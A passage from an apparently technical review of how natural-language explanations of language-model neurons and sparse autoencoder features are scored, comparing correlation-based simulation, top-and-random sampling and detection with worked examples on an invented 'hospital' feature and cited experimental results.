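| ALL | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.030 |
| BROAD | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.029 |

When tied values share their average rank, Spearman correlation effectively counts firings, and it ranks ALL first and PEAK last. When ties are broken arbitrarily, the meaningless order of the tokens where the feature is silent dominates the score. An explanation that perfectly predicts when the feature fires then scores 0.03, and BROAD's thousand false positives barely affect its score.

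Spearman correlation did badly in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments. Its score dropped for only 64% of neurons in the missing-labels test and 49% in the extra-labels test, and it came last at picking out the known correct explanations, with a score of 0.085. The researchers attribute this to the large majority of inputs that neither activate the neuron nor fit the concept. Their results on simulated neurons support this: adding extra labels lowered the score every time at an activation frequency of 10%, but in only 5.6% of cases at 1%. They rank elements from 1 (smallest) to n (largest), which suggests that they did not average ties. If so, their handling of ties explains part of the poor result.

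Averaging would not fully solve the problem in simulation scoring, because the simulator's predictions are rarely tied. They are weighted averages of probabilities, so one silent token might get 0.013 and another 0.011, and these tiny differences determine the predicted ranks of all 99,000 silent tokens. Even a simulator that ranked every firing token above every silent one could score at most 0.17 on the invented feature. If the feature fired on 0.1% of tokens instead of 1%, the maximum would be about 0.05.

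The choice of correlation can also change which simulator scores higher. Chen compared GPT-4's published predictions for 400 GPT-2 neurons with those of Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The excerpts included each neuron's strongest activations. Jev's Pearson correlation averaged 0.197, clearly ahead of GPT-4's 0.160. Its Spearman correlation averaged 0.074 against GPT-4's 0.083, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

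## How top-and-random sampling raises correlation scores

The explanations PEAK, ALL and BROAD score 0.96, 0.57 and 0.40 on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. Running a simulator like GPT-4 on that much text for every neuron would be too expensive, so Bills and colleagues scored each GPT-2 neuron on a few short sequences, half of them chosen because the neuron fired strongly there. All three explanations score higher on this kind of sample.

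### The sample and the reasons for it

According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's scores were based on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of choosing test sequences. Random-only scoring uses five sequences drawn uniformly at random. Top-and-random scoring uses five sequences that contain some of the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones, so the correlation is calculated over 640 tokens.

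Random-only scores are easier to interpret. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that they reflect how a neuron behaves on the kind of text the model was trained on. But a small random sample may contain few tokens on which the neuron fires strongly, and few on which the simulator predicts strong firing.

The invented feature shows how noisy this gets. Five random sequences contain 320 tokens, so on average they include about three firings and only 0.32 occurrences of "hospital". If firings were scattered independently, 73% of these samples would have no "hospital" at all. In those samples, PEAK would predict zero everywhere and its correlation would be undefined, while ALL would score 1 if at least one weaker medical word appeared. In a sample with one "hospital" and three weaker words, PEAK scores 0.99 and ALL 0.64. Which explanation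 scores higher therefore depends on whether "hospital" happens to appear. A rarer feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 would not fire at all in 97% of the samples.

Atkinson and Feucht give this rarity as OpenAI's main reason for adding top-activating text. OpenAI's other reason, they write, is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a short and complete explanation may not exist. The OpenAI team still wanted to know how well its method would work if that problem were solved. A neuron's strongest activations more often share a single theme, so they are a rough substitute for a neuron with one meaning.

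Both reasons are sound, but the second changes what the score measures. A neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs can get a high score for "snow". The score is therefore a fair test of whether GPT-4 can describe a single theme, but a poor test of whether "snow" describes the neuron.

Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI's scores on random text are generally low and fall in deeper layers, and that the top-and-random scores are more encouraging. The top-and-random scores are still not high. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) puts the average in OpenAI's release at 0.15, and only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. Even on a favourable sample, an explanation scores poorly if the simulator predicts activations on the wrong tokens of the top sequences.

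The neurons themselves seem to be part of the reason for the low scores. The OpenAI team also searched for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and adjusted each one to fit the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, these directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random text, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. But the team optimized the directions for a high score, so some of the gain may come from weaknesses in the score.

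Including top-activating text raises scores in three ways. It makes firings more common, so false alarms lower the score less. It reduces the share of activations that fall between the weakest and the strongest. It also raises the score of a simulator that can distinguish strongly activating passages from random ones, even if the simulator can't identify which tokens in them activate the neuron or feature.

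### False alarms cost less when firings are common

Suppose a predictor catches 80% of a feature's firings and raises a false alarm on 1% of the items where the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires on half of 100,000 items, the predictor makes 40,000 correct positive predictions and 500 false alarms. If the feature fires on only 1 item in 1,000, the predictor makes 80 correct positive predictions and 999 false alarms. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, more than nine in ten of its positive predictions are wrong.

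The effect on the correlation follows from the Pearson formula. Let g be the share of items that fire, t the share of firing items that the predictor marks as firing, and f the share of silent items that it wrongly marks as firing. Firing and prediction each take the value 1 or 0. The predictor then marks a share q = gt + (1 − g)f of all items as firing.

The covariance is the share of items that are 1 on both counts minus the product of the two averages, or gt − gq. Substituting for q turns this into g(1 − g)(t − f). The variances are g(1 − g) and q(1 − q), so

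r = (t − f) √[g(1 − g) / (q(1 − q))]

With t at 0.80 and f at 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Share of items that fire | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The correlation is slightly lower at 1 in 2 than at 1 in 10 because missed firings make up a larger share of the predictor's negative predictions. Below 1 in 10, false alarms have the larger effect and the score falls quickly.

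Top-activating sequences have a large effect on the score for a rare feature, even though the feature doesn't usually fire on half the sampled tokens. If a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000, five top sequences guarantee at least five firings among the 640 tokens, or 1 in 128. The same predictor would score 0.55 on that sample, compared with 0.08 on ordinary text. The invented feature fires on 1.25% of the sampled tokens (eight of 640), close to its natural rate of 1%, but the share of tokens that are "hospital" rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%. The sample raises scores more for rarer features, and most SAE features are much rarer than the invented one.

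### Errors that the random half does not contain

An explanation can lose points only for mistakes that occur in the sample. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, only five of the ten sequences are random, so most false alarms are unlikely to appear.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000". The proposed explanation is "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong about "2001". The explanation is correct on the top sequences, which all contain "2000". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in at least one of the five random sequences. If n% of sequences in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − n%)⁵, or about 5n% when n is small. If 1 sequence in 1,000 contains it, the mistake would go unpenalized about 99.5% of the time, and the explanation could score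 a perfect 1.

The mistake could also show up in the top sequences, a possibility the argument leaves out. Some of them might contain both 2000 and 2001, because text that mentions 2000 often mentions 2001 too. False alarms on related words are therefore easier to catch than the formula implies. They would be missed more often when the words share a category but seldom appear in the same passage.

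Suppose "hotel" is as common as "hospital" and never makes the invented feature fire. The explanation "the word hospital or the word hotel" scores 0.68 on ordinary text, well below PEAK's 0.96. In a top-and-random sample, there is a 73% chance that the random half contains no "hotel", in which case the explanation gets exactly the same score as PEAK. A single "hotel" in that half would lower the explanation's score to about 0.91.

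Oikarinen and colleagues measured the problem with their extra-labels test, which roughly doubles an explanation's positive labels by adding random ones. Their top-and-random sample had 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random inputs. The table shows how often the added labels lowered the correlation for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The last column gives the chance that at least one added label falls among 25 random inputs, which is 1 − (1 − g)²⁵, where g is the activation frequency.

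| Activation frequency | Score dropped | Chance of an added label among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The two columns nearly agree, so the simple argument about "2001" explains almost the whole result. The score falls when the random half includes a false alarm and otherwise stays the same. At the frequencies typical of SAE features, an explanation that covers twice as many inputs as it should would nearly always keep the same score.

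With uniform sampling, the score dropped every time at all five frequencies, but the comparison is not quite even, because each uniform test used 500,000 inputs and each top-and-random test used 50. A uniform sample of 50 would also fail for rare features. If a feature fires on 0.1% of inputs, only about 5% of such samples would include a firing. The top-and-random test therefore fails as much because it has few random inputs as because it includes top-activating ones. The shortage of random inputs is hard to notice because the top-activating half ensures that a correlation can always be calculated.

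Results for real neurons were less extreme. The extra labels lowered the top-and-random score for 60% of them on average, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. Removing half the correct labels lowered the score for 88% of them, compared with 99.4% under uniform sampling.

Real explanations are also too broad in less random ways, which top-and-random sampling detects a little better. In one image classifier, the researchers replaced each class with the next broader category instead of adding random labels. The top-and-random score dropped for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% with random labels, while the uniform score dropped for 99.6%. The top-and-random score probably dropped more often than with random labels because pictures from neighbouring classes activate a neuron fairly strongly, so some of them get into the top half and lower the score.

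Top-and-random sampling also made it harder to pick out the right explanation for neurons whose meaning the researchers already knew. On this test, scored from about 0 to 1, Pearson correlation's score fell from 0.877 with uniform sampling to 0.661. Recall alone scored 0.672. The drop to near recall's score fits the researchers' view that oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall. Some of the drop may be noise from using so few inputs, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

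Spearman correlation moved the other way, from 0.085 to 0.342, probably because the sample removes most of the silent inputs.

OpenAI's method was known to produce explanations that were too broad. The paper by Bills and colleagues credits a team member with first noticing that they were "overly broad". The top-and-random sample was therefore least able to reveal the kind of mistake that GPT-4 tended to make.

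### Weaker activations almost disappear

The five top sequences are the ones with the strongest activations among Lee and colleagues' 60,000 excerpts. The excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, and at the invented feature's rates about 3,840 of those tokens would be "hospital", so all five top sequences would contain that word. A weaker activation can enter the sample only if it is in a top sequence with "hospital" or in the random half.

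In a typical top-and-random sample for the invented feature, each of the five top sequences has one "hospital" and no other medical words. The random half has three weaker medical words and three of BROAD's false alarms, both about average for 320 tokens. All other tokens have zero activation, and no explanation predicts a firing on them.

| Explanation | Correlation on ordinary text | Correlation on the ten sequences |
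|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ALL | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| BROAD | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| "Medical words other than hospital" | 0.28 | 0.07 |

PEAK now looks perfect. It misses three of the sample's eight firings, but those three account for only 0.6% of the summed squared activation.

ALL's score rises more than PEAK's. The sample has five strong tokens and three weak ones, so the best single strength to predict rises from 1.9 to 6.6, which is much closer to the true value for "hospital". ALL gains because the sample contains less of the variation in strength that its explanation fails to predict, not because the explanation has become any better at predicting strength.

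BROAD's score rises for the same reason, and also because false alarms are rarer relative to real firings in the sample. BROAD has one false alarm for every real firing on ordinary text, but only three for every eight real firings in the sample. These false alarms put its score 30% below ALL's on ordinary text and 15% below on the sample.

The last explanation in the table moves in the opposite direction, and its score falls to almost nothing.

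The example exaggerates how much the sample raises ALL's score, because a real passage about a hospital would probably also mention nurses or surgery. If each top sequence had two of these weakly activating words, ALL would score 0.65, much closer to its 0.57 on ordinary text, and PEAK would still score 0.99. The size of the increase in ALL's score therefore depends on whether weak activations occur near strong ones.

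The invented feature has only two levels, so it has no activations in the middle of the range. Suppose it had a third level, an activation of 5 on 100 tokens of the word "clinic". These tokens would contribute 19% of the summed squared activation, so they would matter even by the standard that favours peaks. On ordinary text, the explanation "the word hospital or the word clinic" would score 0.92 and "the word hospital" would score 0.86. But 73% of random halves would contain no "clinic", and if the top sequences contained none either, the two explanations would get the same score.

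Top-and-random sampling can thus raise the score of an explanation that is too narrow and fail to lower the score of one that is too broad. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* describes only the second problem. It warns that the method penalizes predictions that are too low more than those that are too high, and so tends to accept overly broad explanations. This holds for words that an explanation wrongly includes, but not for weak activations that it leaves out, because the sample contains hardly any of them. The explanation "the word hospital or the word hotel" makes both mistakes and will usually score close to 1.

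### An audit of the highest-scoring explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* also evaluated OpenAI's best explanations with a different kind of test. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8.

They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To look for missed firings, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the rest and any ambiguous cases.

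The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of 0, so the real explanations were informative. But the neurons did not fire on about a third of the words predicted from their explanations, and half of the firings were not predicted. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in a test sentence but not on "Thursday". Another, whose explanation was four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

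These false alarms do little to lower the score on a top-and-random sample. If a neuron's strongest sequences all contain "Wednesday", the simulator scores well with the explanation "days of the week", and only by luck would five random sequences include a "Thursday" where it wrongly predicts an activation.

The audit and the original score also differ in ways unrelated to sampling. GPT-3.5's lists give rare and common words equal weight, so a precision of 0.64 describes the range of words an explanation names. Precision could be higher or lower on ordinary text, where common words dominate.

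The audit also counted any activation above zero as a firing. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function that often produces small positive values, and OpenAI's score gives these almost no weight. Some of the missed firings may therefore have been very weak. But when the researchers fitted a small classifier to each neuron's activation instead of using zero as the threshold, F1 rose only to 0.60, so the choice of threshold does not seem to explain most of the errors.

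Within the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. A neuron with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to have an accurate explanation than one with 0.82, so ranking the highest-scoring explanations by score reveals little about their accuracy. But all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to hide a relationship that might be clear over the whole scale. The result therefore does not show that a score of 0.8 is no better than one of 0.2.

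### Credit for recognising the right passage

A simulator can also score well by identifying which sequences are the top ones. Suppose a feature fires on many of the words in reports of hockey matches, and its explanation is "text about hockey". A simulator could predict 5 for every token in the hockey passages and 0 for every other token. Its predictions wouldn't distinguish the words in the passages that make the feature fire from those that don't, but they would be higher in the half of the sample where the true activations are higher.

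Chen separates this kind of credit from skill at locating tokens. Each activation equals the average for its sequence plus a deviation from that average, and the same goes for each prediction. Let η² be the share of the variation in true activations that lies between sequence averages, and η̂² the same share for the predictions. Let r_w be the correlation between the true and predicted deviations within sequences, and r_b the correlation between the true and predicted sequence averages. The pooled correlation is then

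r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The part before the plus sign comes from locating tokens within sequences, and the part after it comes from telling sequences apart. In the hockey example, the predictions never vary within a sequence, so η̂ is 1 and the first part is zero. The score is then r_b η, which can't be larger than η. A simulator that predicted each sequence's true average at every token would score exactly η.

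η depends on how often a feature fires in the top sequences. If it fires at the same strength on a share h of the tokens there and never fires in the random half, η equals √[h / (2 − h)].

| Firing tokens in each 64-token top sequence | Score for knowing only the sequence averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 1 |

The invented feature fires once in each top sequence, so an explanation that only identified the right sequences would score just 0.08. Its scores are inflated almost entirely because false alarms lower the score less and weak activations are missing from the sample. Identifying the right sequences helps much more when a feature stays active through long passages. If a feature fires on half the tokens in the hockey reports, the explanation "text about hockey" can score 0.58 without any information about individual words.

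Chen measured this on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, using the sequences on which OpenAI had scored them.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each sequence's true average activation, repeated for all its tokens | 0.288 |
| 1 for every token in the first five sequences, 0 for the rest | 0.227 |
| GPT-4's simulation from the explanation | 0.160 |

The average of 0.288 is about what the formula gives when each top sequence has ten firing tokens. No simulator could use this prediction, because it requires the true activations, but the prediction's score is the upper limit on what a simulator can score by telling the sequences apart.

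The rule in the middle row uses neither activations nor an explanation. It marks everything in the first five sequences, which are the top half of the sample because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating sequences first. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons, though its score is somewhat optimistic because Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order of the sequences. The result shows how much of the score can come from the way the sample is built, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 earned its score this way.

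GPT-4 did have some skill at locating tokens. Within sequences, where recognising a passage doesn't raise the score, its predictions had a low average correlation of 0.143 with the true activations. The pooled score of 0.160 could not have shown this skill on its own.

The split also affects comparisons between simulators. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on these neurons, but 0.027 of that lead came from telling sequences apart and only 0.010 from locating tokens within them. Someone who saw only the pooled scores would therefore overestimate Jev's advantage at predicting individual tokens. Jev relied on the explanations for both tasks, since its score fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when Chen gave it explanations of other neurons.

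Top-and-random sampling may raise scores less for SAE features, at least when the sample doesn't consist of the strongest sequences. For each of 49 features of a GPT-2 SAE, Chen took five 64-token windows around places where the feature fired and added five random windows. Predictions based only on each window's average activation scored 0.166. Jev scored 0.331, of which 0.285 came from differences within windows and 0.045 from differences between them.

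Chen recommends reporting the within-sequence part of simulation scores. This removes the credit for recognising passages, but it doesn't restore the false alarms or weak activations missing from the sample. On the invented feature's ten sequences, the within-sequence correlation is 1.00 for PEAK and 0.84 for ALL, almost the same as their pooled scores.

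## Detection: scoring whole excerpts as firing or silent

Detection leaves activation strength out of the score. The scorer, the language model that tests the explanation, only predicts whether the feature fires somewhere in an excerpt. An excerpt with "nurse" at an activation of 1 therefore counts as much as one with "hospital" at 10, and the relative weight of strong and weak activations in the score depends on which excerpts the researchers choose.

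### From the prompt to a score

In Paulo and colleagues' version, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked excerpts in random order. It returns a list of five digits, with a 1 for each excerpt that fits the explanation and a 0 for each that doesn't.

The prompt includes a few solved examples. In one, the explanation is about positions in American football, "specifically the tight end position". The correct answers count an excerpt about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard as matches, but not one about a defensive end, which is also a football position. The instruction to return 1 "if the sentence is correctly labeled" makes sense for fuzzing but not for detection, where the excerpts have no labels. van der Ben and colleagues use the same wording. Scorers seem to work despite it, since real explanations score well above randomly assigned ones.

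Let t be the share of firing excerpts that the scorer accepts and f the share of silent excerpts that it wrongly accepts. Balanced accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2. It can differ from plain accuracy only when the two groups differ in size. EleutherAI's first version had 50 firing excerpts and 20 silent ones, so a scorer that accepted everything would have had a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

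Some researchers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead. This measure suits a scorer that gives each excerpt a number, such as the probability that the scorer answers yes. The ROC curve plots t against f as the cut-off for a yes moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the chance that a random firing excerpt gets a higher number than a random silent one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

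If the scorer answers only 1 or 0, a firing excerpt scores higher than a silent one with probability t(1 − f), and they tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). AUC counts a tie as half, so it equals (t + 1 − f)/2, which is again balanced accuracy. Van der Ben and colleagues report AUC, but their prompt asks for 1s and 0s, so their AUC should equal balanced accuracy.

### Explanations as classifiers

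Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a binary classifier that separates text on which the feature fires from text on which it doesn't. They compare SAE activations to other data with many zeros, which statisticians often model with a fixed value of zero for most cases and a separate distribution for the rest. They estimate that an SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts, so they consider it more important to tell these contexts apart from the silent ones than to predict how strongly the feature fires in each.

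One argument for detection is that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of a feature's variance, which is true only if the feature's non-zero activations are fairly even. The classifier view doesn't depend on that claim, because someone who wants to know when a feature is active needs a yes or a no, and detection tests that. However, detection gives the same score to ALL and "10 for hospital, 1 for any other medical word", although only the second predicts the activations correctly.

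### How the firing excerpts set the weighting

The firing half of the score, t, is an average over the firing excerpts in the test. If a tenth of those excerpts come from one part of the activation range, that part has a tenth of the weight in t and a twentieth of the weight in the whole score.

Paulo and colleagues sort a feature's firing excerpts from weakest to strongest, divide them into ten equally large groups (deciles), and draw ten excerpts from each, so every decile has the same weight. A random draw of firing excerpts would also weight the deciles equally on average, but it could happen to include few strong ones.

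For the invented feature, with one token per item, the top decile contains the 100 occurrences of "hospital" and the other nine contain the weaker medical words. PEAK matches 10 of the 100 firing items and none of the silent ones, so its score is (0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.55. If all the firing items come from the top decile, they are all "hospital" and PEAK scores 1.

| Explanation | Detection, ten items per decile | Detection, top items only | Correlation on ordinary text |
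|---|---|---|---|
| PEAK | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| ALL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| BROAD | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.40 |
| "Medical words other than hospital" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

With decile sampling, PEAK scores barely above chance, even though it covers 92% of the feature's summed squared activation. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the middle half of randomly assigned explanations scored between 0.45 and 0.58, so PEAK's score would not distinguish it from a random explanation. The explanation in the last row leaves out the strongest activations but scores 0.95.

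These results depend on the groups being the same size. If the groups instead covered equal ranges of activation, only two would contain any firings, one with "hospital" and one with the weaker words. Drawing equally from both would raise PEAK's score to 0.75.

Raising the threshold for firing from zero to 5 would raise PEAK's score to 1.00. ALL's score would fall only slightly, to 0.995, because its 900 false alarms would be less than 1% of the silent tokens.

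### Which pipelines test the whole range

EleutherAI's first version drew five firing excerpts per decile, and Paulo and colleagues doubled that. Both therefore test the whole range evenly.

For each feature, the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) gives the scorer 14 sequences: two of the most strongly activating, two "importance-weighted" ones and ten random ones. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the importance-weighted sequences are drawn from below the top peaks with probability proportional to their activation, and a token counts as firing if its activation exceeds 1% of the maximum.

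Selecting in proportion to activation amounts to using the summed measure of coverage. If the activations on "hospital" varied slightly around 10, removing the twelve highest would leave about 880 units of activation on "hospital" and 900 on the other medical words. The two importance-weighted items would then typically be one "hospital" and one weaker word. PEAK would miss only the weaker word and score 0.93 (13 of 14 items). The benchmark reports plain accuracy, so an explanation that matched nothing would still score 0.71 for rejecting the ten random items.

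In their 2026 reliability study, van der Ben and colleagues tested detection only at the top of the activation range, comparing the ten most strongly activating sequences with ten random ones. Their explainer also worked from strongly activating sequences. They found detection the most stable of the four scores they examined, but they measured its stability only as a test of peak activations.

| Pipeline | Firing excerpts | Silent or random excerpts | Typical score for PEAK |
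|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 5 per decile | 20 | 0.55 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 10 per decile | 100 | 0.55 |
| *SAEBench* | 2 top, 2 importance-weighted | 10 | 0.93 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 10 top | 10 | 1.00 |

All four papers call their method detection or describe it as similar, but the same explanation of the same feature can look almost worthless or perfect depending on which part of the activation range the firing excerpts come from. A detection score means little unless the paper also reports which part was sampled.

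### Over-broad explanations of rare features

According to Paulo and colleagues, detection measures both precision and recall because the test includes silent excerpts. But it measures precision only weakly. BROAD is wrong about half of the tokens it predicts will fire, yet it scores 0.995.

Balanced accuracy depends on the share of firing excerpts a predictor catches and the share of silent excerpts it wrongly flags, but not on how often the feature fires. A predictor that catches 80% of firing excerpts and wrongly flags 1% of silent ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.895 for any feature. But the correlation between its predictions and the true labels falls from 0.80 when half of all excerpts fire to 0.08 when 1 in 10,000 do.

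Oikarinen and colleagues worked out how much balanced accuracy drops when a perfect explanation becomes too broad. Let g be the share of items on which the feature fires. Doubling the number of positive labels adds false alarms on another g of all items, and these must fall among the 1 − g that are silent. The share of silent items that the explanation gets wrong is therefore g/(1 − g). Balanced accuracy gives the silent items half the weight, so the drop is

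g / (2(1 − g))

For a rare feature this is close to g/2, which is almost zero. Removing half the correct labels halves t and lowers the score by 0.25 at any frequency.

| Share of items that fire | Drop when the labels double | Drop when half the labels go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.056 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.25 |

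The team's simulations gave the same numbers, which explain why balanced accuracy fails their extra-labels test. Much worse explanations also score well. If a feature fires on 1 item in 10,000, an explanation that covers 100 times as many items as it should still scores 0.995.

Top-and-random sampling has a similar weakness, which a larger random sample would reduce, but adding silent excerpts doesn't help with balanced accuracy. For the over-broad explanation "the word stop", suppose that 1 silent excerpt in 1,000 contains the word. A sample of 20 silent excerpts has a 2% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has a chance of about 10%. But a single mistake lowers the score by 0.025 in the smaller sample and 0.005 in the larger, so the average penalty is 0.0005 in both, though the larger sample gives a less noisy score.

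Long excerpts reduce the problem for features that are not very rare. An excerpt of 32 tokens is silent only if all its tokens are. If the invented feature's firings were scattered at random, about 27% of excerpts would contain one, and about 28% of the silent excerpts would contain one of BROAD's false alarms. BROAD's score would fall to 0.86, while PEAK's would barely change, at 0.56. Words on related subjects tend to appear together, so BROAD's score would probably fall less than this in practice. For a feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000, an equally over-broad explanation would still score 0.998.

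### Harder silent excerpts

The usual remedy is to select the silent excerpts deliberately rather than at random. Paulo and colleagues point out that random excerpts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, because they are unlikely to contain the word. Excerpts on which a similar feature fires are more likely to contain it.

In 2024, EleutherAI tried using excerpts from similar features as counterexamples, where "similar" meant having a similar direction in the model's internal space. Similar features often fire on the same text, so the feature under test may also fire on these excerpts. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem and left the results in an appendix.

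*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) builds a separate score on the idea because many features share the same explanation. In one published collection, "plural nouns" describes 101 features. The method, discrimination scoring, finds the features whose firing overlaps most with the target's. It then pairs text from the target with text from each of these neighbours and has a language model rate how well each text fits the explanation. The score is the share of pairs in which the target's text gets the higher rating. "Plural nouns" could do well in detection and still score near 0.5 here if the neighbours also fire on plural nouns.

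The paper also suggests dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This correction needs no further calls to a language model, but it is crude. If two features shared a perfectly accurate explanation, each feature's score would drop from 1 to 0.5, the score of a random guess.

Harder excerpts make false alarms count. If half the silent items in the invented feature's test were words that BROAD wrongly includes, its score would fall from 0.995 to about 0.75, and if all of them were, it would fall to 0.50. ALL would stay at 1.00 and PEAK at 0.55. But BROAD's score would then depend on how many hard items the researchers put in, just as PEAK's depends on where they draw the firing ones from. Hard items also make SAEs harder to compare, because features in larger SAEs tend to be more specific and to have closer neighbours, so their explanations would face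 a harder test.

### Explanations written from top, random and stratified excerpts

Decile sampling can show where in the activation range an explanation fails. Paulo and colleagues used it to compare three ways of choosing excerpts for the explainer: taking the strongest, sampling randomly from those that fire, or taking a fixed number from each part of the range. They tested more than 500 features, each with 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts. The features came from a 131,000-entry SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations.

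| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Median detection score | Middle half of features |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.72 | 0.62–0.82 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Spread over the range | 0.74 | 0.64–0.85 |
| None (randomly assigned explanation) | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 |

The medians differ by only 0.02, far less than features differ from one another. Explanations written from the strongest excerpts were better at rejecting silent text but worse at recognising firing text, especially in the lower deciles. The other explanations also lost accuracy on weak activations, but less. The gain on silent text and the loss on weak activations are larger than the difference in medians, but they nearly cancel when balanced accuracy combines them.

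For the same reason, a single detection score is hard to interpret. A score of 0.74 could come from 74% accuracy on both silent and firing excerpts, or from 100% accuracy on silent excerpts and 48% on firing ones. Reporting the two accuracies separately, with t broken down by decile, would distinguish these cases.

Individual features show much bigger differences, in both directions. One feature fires on "buffer" and related words. When the explainer saw only the strongest excerpts, it described the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects, and the explanation scored 0.74. When it saw excerpts from the whole activation range, it added zones, cushions, "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation scored 0.93. The additional firings share a spelling with "buffer" more than a meaning, and the strongest excerpts don't reveal them.

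Another feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. An explanation based on its strongest excerpts identified this theme and scored 0.89. When the explainer was given random firing excerpts, it missed the theme and described words next to prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The weaker examples seem to have obscured a pattern that held for most of the activation range, since an explanation that fitted only the strongest activations could not have scored 0.89 on this test.

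EleutherAI had found the same pattern in GPT-2, where explanations based on the top excerpts did worse than those based on the whole distribution. The researchers say this makes sense, because an explainer should do better when its examples resemble the test. Sampling the whole range therefore helps partly because the test also covers the whole range. Paulo and colleagues note that the advantage would not have appeared if they had scored the explanations only on the strongest excerpts.

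### What detection costs

Testing 200 excerpts per feature is practical only because each excerpt needs so little output. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
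| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, which needs token probabilities that the leading closed models don't provide. Those models have to write out a prediction for every token instead, which costs more than 30 times as much as detection. Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama for the same explanations, but the two gave similar detection scores, so researchers can use the cheaper model for detection with little effect on the scores.

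Prices have changed since these estimates, but simulation will still need several times as many tokens as detection. This difference affects how the scores weight strong and weak activations. Researchers oversample the top excerpts in simulation largely because they can afford so few, while detection is cheap enough to cover every activation decile.

### The right excerpt for the wrong reason

A detection score depends only on recognising the right passages, whereas a simulation score also depends on locating the right tokens within them. The explanation "the word 'the' in medical text" would therefore get a high detection score, even though the invented feature never fires on "the". Most medical excerpts of 32 tokens contain "the", so a scorer would accept nearly the same excerpts as it would for ALL.

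The opposite mistake, being too vague about context, can lower the score a great deal. One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", describes the token reasonably well but is vague about the context. Because such verbs are so common, the explanation gave the scorer little help in telling the excerpts apart. The scorer rejected excerpts in which the feature fired and accepted others in which it was silent, for a detection score of 0.43, which is below chance.

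## Fuzzing: scoring marked tokens

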